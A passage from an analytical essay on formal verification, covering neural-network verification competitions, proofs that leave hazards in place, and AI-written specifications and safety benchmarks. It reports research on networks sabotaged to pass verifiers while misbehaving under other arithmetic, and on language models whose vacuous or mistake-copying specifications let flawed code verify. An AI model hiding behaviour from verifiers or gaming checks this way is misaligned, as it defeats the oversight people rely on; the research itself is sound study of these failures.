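| Traffic signs | West University of Timișoara | Local robustness (images) | Extended | 1 |
| MetaRoom | Carnegie Mellon and Illinois | Robustness to camera movement | Regular | 6 |
| cersyve | Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon | A controller's safety certificate holds in every state | Regular | 6 |
| safeNLP | Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar | Robustness to rewording of sentences | Regular | 7 |
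| TLL Verify Bench | UC Irvine | The output stays above or below a random number | Regular | 7 |
| SAT ReLU | University of Manchester | Logic puzzles with known answers | Regular | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | None named | The advisory is acceptable in given encounters | Regular | 7 |
| MalBeWare | None named | No description (a malware classifier) | Regular | 6 |
| CCTSDB | None named | No description | Extended | 2 |
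| Collins Aerospace | None named | No description | Extended | 2 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks cover only robustness, six of them in the plain image version. Seven specify properties of the task the network performs: NN4Sys, cGAN, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf, cersyve and ACAS Xu. Collins RUL CNN includes both kinds. Four exist mainly to test or compare verifiers, and three have no description. Robustness is the largest group but makes up less than half of the benchmarks. It accounts for about 63 percent of instances, though half of those come from safeNLP.

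The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed at least seven benchmarks, and teams with a tool in the 2025 results proposed at least 12. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN beat the runner-up, NeuralSAT, by 137 points out of 1,600. Without the four regular benchmarks its team proposed, its lead would have been 21 points out of 1,200. This doesn't show that the team picked problems to suit its tool. It has won every year since 2021, and a team that works on large networks will naturally propose large networks as benchmarks and do well on them. But we could reasonably expect the same result when competitors help choose the benchmarks.

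### What the vote left in the extended track

The extended track contains some of the applications where a failure would matter most. One benchmark concerns the power grid, another the stability of a flying drone and a third the detection of objects in images. This doesn't necessarily mean that the teams voted for unimportant problems.

The rest of the table doesn't support that reading very well. The vote put four of the ten robustness benchmarks in the extended track, but only two of the seven about the network's job. It also kept cersyve, which addresses much the same kind of question as the drone benchmark, in the regular track.

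Most of the extended benchmarks use networks that are hard for tools to handle. ViT uses a transformer, VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, the traffic sign networks round their internal values to plus or minus one, and ml4acopf includes sines and cosines. A team that wants a good ranking has a reason to vote for benchmarks its tool can handle, so a rule that requires half the votes will tend to select benchmarks that most tools support. On average, six tools appear in the results for a regular benchmark and about three for an extended one. Being in the extended track may itself cause some of that gap, since teams have less reason to prepare for a track that doesn't affect their ranking. LSNC-ReLU doesn't fit the pattern of difficult networks, because its network has 275 parameters and uses only the most common kind of unit, yet α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results.

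If this account is right, voters favoured familiar networks more than they favoured unimportant properties. That bias can still steer research away from hazards, because the networks people want to deploy in dangerous settings are often unfamiliar. But better tools would correct it, whereas they might never correct a preference for unimportant properties.

### Systems cut down to fit the verifier

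Proposers often changed the system before anyone tried to verify it, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce their explanations, which are admirably frank.

NN4Sys covers networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as finding records in a database. The original database index used several networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's prediction determined which network ran next. Verifiers couldn't handle this branching, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job. They say they "tailored the neural networks and their specifications" to suit the competition.

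For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team used transformers with two or three layers and replaced one standard component with one used in earlier verification work. The resulting networks classify about 60 and 62 percent of test images correctly. A proof of local robustness for such a network shows that small changes to a given input don't change its answer, but an application that needed the proof would probably need a more accurate classifier first.

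The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The property holds if at least one of the boxes the detector draws still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A detector could pass even if it also reported an obstacle that wasn't there.

LSNC-ReLU simplifies the world model. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 version, in which the drone's equations of motion contained sines and cosines. For 2025, the proposers removed the trigonometry by training a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's motion. The proof therefore holds for the imitation. Extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two, which the property doesn't include.

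MetaRoom reduces the problem in a different way. It takes a realistic hazard, the movement of an indoor robot's camera, but considers only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The ml4acopf proposal acknowledges that its changes to electricity demand don't exactly match physical laws.

None of this is improper. Engineers routinely simplify systems, and the NN4Sys team presents its benchmark as an early step. But the simplification makes a benchmark's title a poor guide to what a successful proof covers. "Power grid" and "object detection" describe where the problem came from, and the verified system may be much smaller.

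### A language built around robustness

Competition entrants write their properties in a language called VNN-LIB. In the version the competition used up to 2025, a specification consists of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. Local robustness fits this form because the input constraints limit the input to a box around an image, and the output constraints require the right class to score higher than each of the others.

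Many other properties are hard or impossible to express in VNN-LIB. Alberti and colleagues point out that it can't express a property of several networks, such as a requirement that a compressed network give nearly the same answers as the original. Cordeiro and colleagues add that, without special tooling, it can't express hyper-properties, which compare several runs of a network. One example is monotonicity, which requires a larger input to give a larger output. They also complain that the language is verbose. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

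Researchers who want to prove properties that VNN-LIB can't express have to build part of the specification into the network. The LinearizeNN property compares the controller's output with a linear function of its input, which VNN-LIB doesn't allow, so its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output, where the language can refer to it. The power grid team couldn't write sines and cosines in VNN-LIB either, so it added a second part to the network that calculates how badly each physical limit is violated. The specification then only has to require that this number be small.

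CAISAR, Alberti and colleagues' platform, automates such tricks. A user can specify that two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for every valid input. The platform edits the networks so that an ordinary verifier can check the claim, and it can pass the result to nine tools. VNN-LIB therefore mainly made such properties inconvenient rather than impossible to verify. That inconvenience may be enough to cause drift, because a researcher with a deadline can choose local robustness and skip the extra engineering.

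Alberti and colleagues conclude that "the field remains primarily centered on robustness properties", although they mention work on fairness, on changes that preserve an image's meaning and on formal explanations. They have a reason to stress this, since they offer a more expressive language, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin also call local robustness the most widely studied property, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, report that most existing work targets it. None of them counts papers. Robustness accounts for ten of the competition's 25 benchmarks, which suggests that its lead is real but perhaps smaller than these remarks imply. But the organisers want variety, so the competition may be more varied than the literature.

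The order of events also counts slightly against the claim that the field began with the easy case. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verification started with networks that control autonomous systems and only later spread to robustness. ACAS Xu came first, and researchers then took up a property they could write without engineers. This looks somewhat like drift toward the easy case, although growing interest in image recognition could explain it equally well.

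### Growth, harder problems and help from industry

The first competition, in 2020, had five benchmarks. One was ACAS Xu, and the other four used standard collections of handwritten digits or small photographs. In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues count 12 benchmarks in 2022. There were 20 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. A tool can score up to 100 points on each benchmark, so the ranking favours tools that can handle all of them. Brix and colleagues describe this as a valuable incentive to build general methods, though perhaps a daunting one for new teams.

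The clearest evidence against persistent drift comes from the 2026 competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones under the same voting rule. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 extended track had moved to the regular track, including the power grid, drone stability and object detection, while CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace remained in the extended track. More teams voted in 2026, and they may simply have been more generous. Even so, researchers who were avoiding these problems would have had little reason to promote them within a year.

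The specification language has also changed. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can handle nonlinear operations and several networks at once. All the regular benchmarks are now available in both the old and new versions. Four new benchmarks exist only in version 2.0, including one on adaptive cruise control and one on the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks. All four are in the extended track, where most of the awkward problems of 2025 started.

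Proposers also try to keep their problems from being too easy. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic method could verify. For ViT, it also removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The power grid team adjusted the size of the disturbance and the tolerance so that a simple attack would fail. In 2021, the organisers gave one point instead of ten for counterexamples that were easy to find, but they dropped this rule the next year.

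These efforts address the complaint that researchers pick problems they already know how to solve. They do less to show that the problems matter, since choosing a harder image doesn't make the property being proved more important. Relusplitter, for example, takes an old instance and rewrites the network so that it is harder to verify but computes exactly the same function. This is useful for comparing tools, but a proof about the rewritten network establishes nothing new about the system.

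At least one benchmark came from industry. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, proposed networks that estimate how long a component will last, to give researchers a realistic example from future avionics. Two of the benchmark's three kinds of property are local. The third requires the estimate to fall in an expected range when the sensor readings fall in given ranges, and writing it takes an expert. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 instances in 2025. Since 2022, outsiders have been able to propose benchmarks without entering a tool if a team endorses them, so the rules on who may propose can't be the only reason industry has proposed so few.

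### From images to controllers

Control offers a fairly direct example of work on easy properties making harder ones feasible. It depends on how the leading verifiers work.

Given a set of inputs, α,β-CROWN calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, a method known as branch and bound. Much of the skill lies in keeping the ranges narrow. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example, in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1:

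- y₁ = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2.
- y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which also lies between −2 and 2.
- z = y₁ + y₂.

A verifier that uses only the ranges of y₁ and y₂ computes that z lies between −4 and 4. If it also tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on x₁ and x₂, it can simplify z to 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. CROWN, the method at the core of the tool, tracks these dependencies. Its developers introduced it in 2018 to certify robustness.

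The calculation is the same whether the inputs are pixels or the speed and tilt of a drone. To verify stability, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to each state of the system. If V falls at every step, the system has to settle where V is lowest, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Researchers train one network as the controller and another as V, and combine them with a model of the drone's motion. The verifier then has to prove that V falls throughout a region of states. In 2025 α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 instances of LSNC-ReLU, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12.

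The cersyve benchmark applies the same idea to safety. A certificate network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraints and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proposers emphasise that this property covers the whole range of states, whereas most benchmarks cover small regions around known examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving the property in six and refuting it in six.

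In both benchmarks, the proposers built the world model into the network, so the network's outputs describe what happens to the system. The systems are small, with at most six state variables, but tools developed for robustness can prove these claims about outcomes.

The benefit has begun to flow back. The α,β-CROWN team reports that its newest technique for discarding cases cut the running time for Lyapunov problems by more than half, and it uses the technique for other problems too. Fukuda and colleagues, meanwhile, adapted branch and bound to global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs within a large region produce similar outputs:

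For all y and ŷ in the region, if ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ ε, then |N(y) − N(ŷ)| ≤ δ.

Here N is one output of the network and δ is the largest acceptable difference. Their example is adaptive cruise control, where the car shouldn't brake sharply just because a sensor reading changed slightly. Local robustness can't express this because it fixes one of the two inputs in advance. Fukuda and colleagues describe such properties as "much underexplored". Their verifier outperformed earlier approaches on 817 problems, some drawn from ACAS Xu.

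### Incentives, difficulty or stepping stones

The competition results are evidence against one simple version of the difficulty explanation, in which researchers stick to robustness because nobody can verify anything else. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 12 of the 16 regular benchmarks. The other four, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, CORA and MetaRoom, all concern the robustness of image classifiers. The best tool could usually settle a property of a controller or a database once someone had put that property into the required form.

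The difficulty comes before verification, when someone has to find an application, work out what could go wrong, model the surroundings and simplify the system until a verifier can handle it. The work takes expertise that verification researchers may not have, and the competition gives no points for it. The simplified benchmarks do not show whether researchers tried the full system and failed, or never tried it because a smaller one was enough.

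The stepping-stone explanation fits the work on control fairly well, since the same team developed the robustness tools, proposed the drone benchmark and solved it. A sceptic could reply that control needed similar mathematics anyway, and that researchers might have reached stability proofs sooner if they had started with control. One field's history can't settle this, because nobody knows what the field would have achieved otherwise.

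Incentives also remain a plausible explanation. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, three tools solved all 186 instances in 2025 within a limit of 116 seconds each, though some had once taken days. Researchers moved on to new properties of these networks, but they also kept the solved benchmark in the regular track and drew on it for Relusplitter. One 2026 entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic verifier meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to be informative. SuperSimple could make it harder for teams to keep collecting points for solved problems.

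Supporting an unusual network is also getting easier, which should help to tell the explanations apart. Researchers at Stony Brook built vibecheck, the verifier that took second place in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and entered it in every benchmark. If engineering effort was the main obstacle, proposals with fuller systems and richer properties ought to become common within a few years. If they don't, a lack of reward or expertise becomes a more likely reason.

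The competition reports give the outcome of the vote but not each team's ballot, so we can't compare a team's votes with what its tool supported at the time. They also don't list ideas that people dropped before proposing them. The organisers hold the benchmark discussion in public on GitHub, where a patient reader might find some of the reasons for these choices. Learning the rest would require asking the proposers whether they attempted the full system first, and what stopped them.

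## When the proof holds and the hazard remains

A correct proof can leave a hazard in place for any of three reasons:

- Wrong property: the specification requires behaviour that people don't want, so a system has to misbehave to pass.
- Missing property: the specification permits behaviour that people don't want, so a system can misbehave and still pass.
- False assumption: the specification is fine, but the proof relies on something about the system or its surroundings that isn't true.

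### Digits that change inside the certified region

In 2019 researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits. For 87 percent of the test images, they proved that the network would still give the correct label if every pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.4. This limit is about a hundred times the 1/255 typical in local robustness benchmarks.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether the original label is still correct after a change that large. They wrote a program that takes an image of one digit, finds a similar training image of a different digit, and moves the first towards the second as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture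 of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the 100 images the program altered and 88 percent of the 50 altered by hand.

The network kept the original label on 96 percent of the program's images, as expected from the proof. As a result, it agreed with people on only about 60 percent of them (60 percent in the paper's introduction, 63 percent in its results). On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among ten digits.

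The mathematics was correct, but the region in which the label had to stay the same included pictures of other digits. A network that classified those pictures correctly would have violated the property, so the property was clearly wrong.

Training for the property also made networks worse at detecting real changes. On the images that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network matched the new labels 51 percent of the time. A defended network that had scored 60 percent against standard attacks of the same size matched them 8 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against progressively larger changes and found that the more robust ones did worse on the relabelled images. Even training against changes below 0.1 made them somewhat worse.

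Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem because the images in the standard digit collection are centred and upright, and few if any are halfway between two digits. A network can therefore score well using crude cues such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection and hard for an attacker to change. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

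### Why a better distance is hard to find

One might try to repair the property with a better measure of distance, which would keep images of the same digit close together. Tramèr and colleagues define what a perfect measure would have to do. Write O(x) for the label that people give to an image x, and d for the distance. The distance fits human judgement if this holds for all images x, x₁ and x₂:

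If O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

In other words, every picture of a 3 is closer to every other picture of a 3 than to a picture of any other digit. Their lemma states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose you have the distance. Keep one labelled example of each digit, and give any new image the label of the closest example. By the definition, the closest example must be the same digit, so you have a perfect classifier.
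2. Suppose you have a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance satisfies the definition.

Local robustness lets researchers avoid defining what a 3 looks like, but the lemma implies that they can't remove all the errors in this specification without solving that problem. Anyone who had the perfect distance could use it to read digits directly and wouldn't need to verify a different network.

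This rules out a perfect repair, but an imperfect one can still be worthwhile. The simplest is to shrink the region. A change of 1/255 very rarely alters the true label, so proofs at that size largely avoid this defect, though they cover far fewer images. The lemma also matters less when there is a standard other than human judgement. For example, engineers can use the speeds and turning rates of two aircraft to calculate how close the aircraft may safely come, without needing a perfect collision adviser.

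The same problem can arise with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one picture with a pineapple, and produced random noise that was barely visible but counted as an equally large change. A network that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that reacts to them may also react to the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also point to defences for small colour photographs that were meant to withstand changes of 32/255, which other researchers had found large enough to turn one kind of object into another.

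### What proofs prevented in ordinary software

Engineers were proving properties of conventional software before they began verifying neural networks, and testers have looked hard for what those proofs missed. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that much of this translation preserves the code's meaning.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, had at some point turned a valid program into a faulty one without warning.

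In CompCert, six of these errors were in the unverified front end, the part that first reads the code. Two further bugs arose because the developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject numbers that were too large, and luckily it did.

CompCert's verified parts held up well. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the stage where CompCert rewrites code to make it faster, compared with 49 in that stage of GCC and 75 in that stage of LLVM, two widely used compilers. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports by extending the proofs to more of the front end. Yang's team used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations. Their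 tool didn't generate some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion, so these results cover only part of the language.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is a similar study of systems in which several servers hold copies of the same data. It found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the small amount of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

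The bugs in the shim layer came from false assumptions. Verdi's developers assumed that a request would arrive in one piece, but networks often deliver part of it first, which made the server fail. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could destroy data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data.

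A more alarming bug made IronFleet's build tool report success for any code, even code that asserted something false, if the program that searches for proofs crashed. The version that IronFleet's developers distributed included incompatible files that caused this crash.

In both specification bugs, a needed property was missing. A client program for Chapar contained a check that was always true because it tested the wrong variable. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the altered server still passed verification. If the request were a payment, a customer could pay twice.

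IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that they didn't understand the guarantee to cover duplicates, and that the application could remove them itself. The server they released handled duplicates correctly. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but a user who read "verified" would probably have expected the stronger guarantee. The developers later added a comment to the code clarifying the limit.

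Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding an error in the verified protocols, the difficult rules that keep the servers in agreement. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have many more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers put the same resources into other techniques. Neither study makes that comparison, so the studies show that proofs work well where they apply, but not that writing proofs is the best use of a developer's time.

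The 12 protocol bugs were about 2 percent of the 555 bugs in the sample. Around 70 percent were in storage and management tools, which the prototypes' developers had mostly not built, let alone verified. The researchers had chosen a well-defined problem that accounts for few of the bugs found in practice, but protocols are among the hardest things to get right, so it's hard to call their choice a drift towards easy properties.

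### Proofs about networks that nobody runs

Neural network verifiers usually prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the calculation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ should equal 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0 because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format, it gets 1.

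Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this one inside a network that reads digits and used the result to switch the network's behavior. One of their networks classified 98 percent of test images correctly in one format and 0.1 percent in the other. The behavior of another depended on the order of addition. On one graphics processor setup, it classified 0.1 percent of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98 percent when it processed them in batches of ten.

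Szász and colleagues then gave five such networks to eight verifiers, including two from the CROWN family, to which the winner of the verification competition belongs. All eight caught the network that was sensitive to batch size but missed the one that depended on the number format and another that reacted only to a few unusual orders of addition. They also proved that the standard methods give no general guarantee when the order of calculation can vary.

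These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks would break their guarantees. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof with a comfortable margin should still hold. The danger is greater when someone has a motive to hide bad behaviour from a verifier. A partial remedy is to keep the number format and order of calculation constant in the deployed system, and to have the verifier follow both exactly. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions of this kind.

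### When AI writes the code, the specification and the proof

Language models can now write a program, its specification, and the hints a verifier needs to complete a proof. Proofs therefore take much less work, but a single model can also fill every role in self-specification.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested how much such proofs establish. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a published method for writing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs written for a set of simple tasks. But 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition, so their specifications didn't describe what the answer should be. For these programs, the verifier had confirmed more basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops.

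Most of these programs were correct anyway, and about 93 percent of attempts passed the basic tests. On a harder set of tasks, the verifier accepted 92 percent of attempts but only 55 percent passed the tests, so treating the verification rate as the share of correct programs would have been badly misleading. Vempaty and colleagues blame the choice of metric. The published method's own example has no postcondition, and they think the model probably copied its form, though they did not test this separately.

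They also tested their own system, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the code and the proof. The system rejects any proof whose postconditions don't refer to the written specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include poor specifications, mistakes in the tests, and mistakes in the translation to another programming language.

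For the second benchmark, they directly checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. They checked whether each postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and whether the precondition matched the task. Only 41 percent of the specifications passed all the checks. Many programs were therefore probably right even though their specifications would have let a wrong program through.

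Specifications that are true but useless are easy to write. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives a similar example, an assertion that the length of a list is not negative, which holds whether or not the program is correct. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote weak or wrong postconditions that the verifier accepted. Running tests alongside the proof exposed many of these errors.

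Models can also write the wrong property. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave three models each program and its task description, without saying the program was faulty, and asked for a specification. Verification of a faulty program should fail if the specification is faithful to the task. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

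Many of the other specifications were invalid or failed verification for unrelated reasons. The most worrying outcome, a faulty program passing, was fairly rare, at 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 111 of these, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. In the other 74, the specification was too weak to expose it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, had the fewest false passes at 33, but 27 of them came from copying the mistake.

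These counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications with an automatic test that agreed only moderately with human judges. They also ran the models with extended reasoning switched off. Newer models, or the same ones with it switched on, might do better.

Their results for 500 correct programs show how counting successful proofs, an ordinary measure of success, can reward models for copying the code. When the models saw only the code, 22.7 percent of their specifications passed verification. When they also saw the task description, 18.5 percent passed. One task was to count the cells in a growing diamond shape, and its description defined each diamond in terms of the previous one. GPT-5.5 turned this into a specification that the verifier couldn't prove. Without the description, it copied the formula from the code, and the verifier accepted it immediately. A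 developer who counted successful proofs would have preferred the copied formula, even though the other specification was closer to what the task required.

It can also be hard to tell a bad specification from a weak prover. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tried to separate the two. Replacing the models' specifications with human-written ones raised success rates by about 5 percentage points on average, while a stronger prover raised them by about 3. In that experiment, specifications were therefore at least as much of an obstacle as proofs, although both effects were modest.

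Using a second AI system as a checker helps less if both systems tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the probability that the builder makes a given kind of mistake on a task, and t the probability that the checker misses it. Across all tasks, the probability that a mistake gets through is:

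average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the builder makes mistakes on 10 percent of tasks and the checker would miss mistakes on 10 percent. About 1 percent of tasks end with an undetected mistake if the two sets of tasks are unrelated, but 10 percent do if they are the same tasks. Ghanem argues that models with shared training data and methods will tend towards the second case. He also notes that checking code against a specification will not catch an error in the specification itself. He presents his full claim, which covers building, defending and attacking software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

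### Which failures self-specification makes likelier

None of these studies compared a builder's specification with an outsider's for the same system, so their evidence about self-specification is indirect. That evidence also differs between the three kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Cases | How someone could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property | Certified digits; specifications copied from faulty code | Find correct behaviour that the specification rejects |
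| Missing property | Duplicate requests in IronFleet; Chapar's check that was always true; AI-written programs with weak or absent postconditions | Find faulty behaviour that the specification accepts |
| False assumption | Messages and disks in Verdi and Chapar; CompCert's model of the processor; exact arithmetic in neural networks | Test the deployed system under realistic conditions |

Letting researchers choose their own specifications seems most likely to encourage missing properties. Leaving out a property makes the proof easier, and a correct system passes with or without it, so the result doesn't reveal the gap. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap in their specification, but the code carried no explicit warning until outsiders reported it. Verdi's and Chapar's developers did not try to prove that their servers would keep responding, and nine of the eleven bugs in the shim layer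 made servers crash or hang. The developers may have lacked the time to prove more. The missing postconditions in the Dafny experiment suggest that imitation can also produce the same gap without any motive to hide something.

The evidence on wrong properties is mixed. A builder already has the code in mind, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this causes errors, at least for language models. But knowing the code also helps. When the models saw only the task description and the function's inputs and outputs, much as an outside specifier might, just 9.3 percent of their specifications for correct programs passed verification. Wang and colleagues also had a model work out the requirements before it saw the code. This barely changed the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs, from 676 to 680, though a different model or a person might have benefited more.

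The certified digits are a weaker argument against letting researchers choose their own specifications. A larger permitted change looks like a stronger result, so researchers competing on robustness had a reason to increase it. They would have had the same reason if an outside organisation had ranked networks by that number. They also weren't making the mathematics easier for themselves, because the proof was harder at 0.4 than it would have been at 0.1. But they avoided the work of checking what the altered images looked like to people.

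Self-specification has the least obvious connection to false assumptions. Builders usually know more than outsiders about how their system will run, and an outsider who wrote the specification for Verdi might also have assumed that requests arrive whole. Builders still have some room to choose convenient assumptions, such as the assumption in the collision studies that pilots obey perfectly. But outside verification doesn't remove the risk, because a dishonest supplier who knows which number format the verifier uses can build a network that behaves well only in that format.

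## What safety benchmarks measure when their authors define safety

Researchers can formally prove a property only if they can write it as mathematics. Nobody has a formula for "don't help people commit crimes", so researchers who study chatbots and AI agents mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its author decides what safety means, and developers can usually choose which benchmarks to report, so either can pick a convenient specification.

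### From an idea to a score

To measure bias, an author has to decide which groups and situations to cover, write questions about them, define a good answer and reduce thousands of answers to one number. In BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, one question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Developers usually report the share of right answers as the score.

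Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that a model might answer a question on BBQ, a bias benchmark, wrongly because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies releasing commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

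The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 percent of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed a larger share of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records,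 would give the program that always answers "unsafe" 0.5, no better than guessing. F1 is a standard measure and this weakness is well known, so its use here needn't reflect a wish for flattering results.

AgentHarm, another benchmark, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Wang, Han and colleagues compared 18 models. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4 percent of the safe records in R-Judge, the worst result of the 18. They stress that the disagreement doesn't make either benchmark invalid, because the two test different behaviours. But a developer who can choose which benchmark to report can pick the one that ranks its model higher.

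Authors also have to choose who grades the answers. Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effect was largest where a language model graded free-form answers. In comparisons between those benchmarks and the rest, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

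### A count of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of these choices, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched the main machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "alignment", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read the abstracts and kept papers that introduced a safety-related benchmark.

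Two of the researchers first compared their answers on ten items to agree on definitions. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks and classified them in batches, and a second person checked each classification. New batches revealed no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but the team continued to 210 to make sure.

| What the researchers counted | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Tests known risks with preset triggers | 170 |
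| Looks for new forms of risks that people already anticipate | 33 |
| Covers problems well documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Looks for unforeseen risks | 2 |
| Uses fixed test data | 186 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 |
| Tests a single exchange with one model | 143 |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
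| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Justifies those levels | 14 |

The first four rows are exclusive categories and add up to 210. The others overlap.

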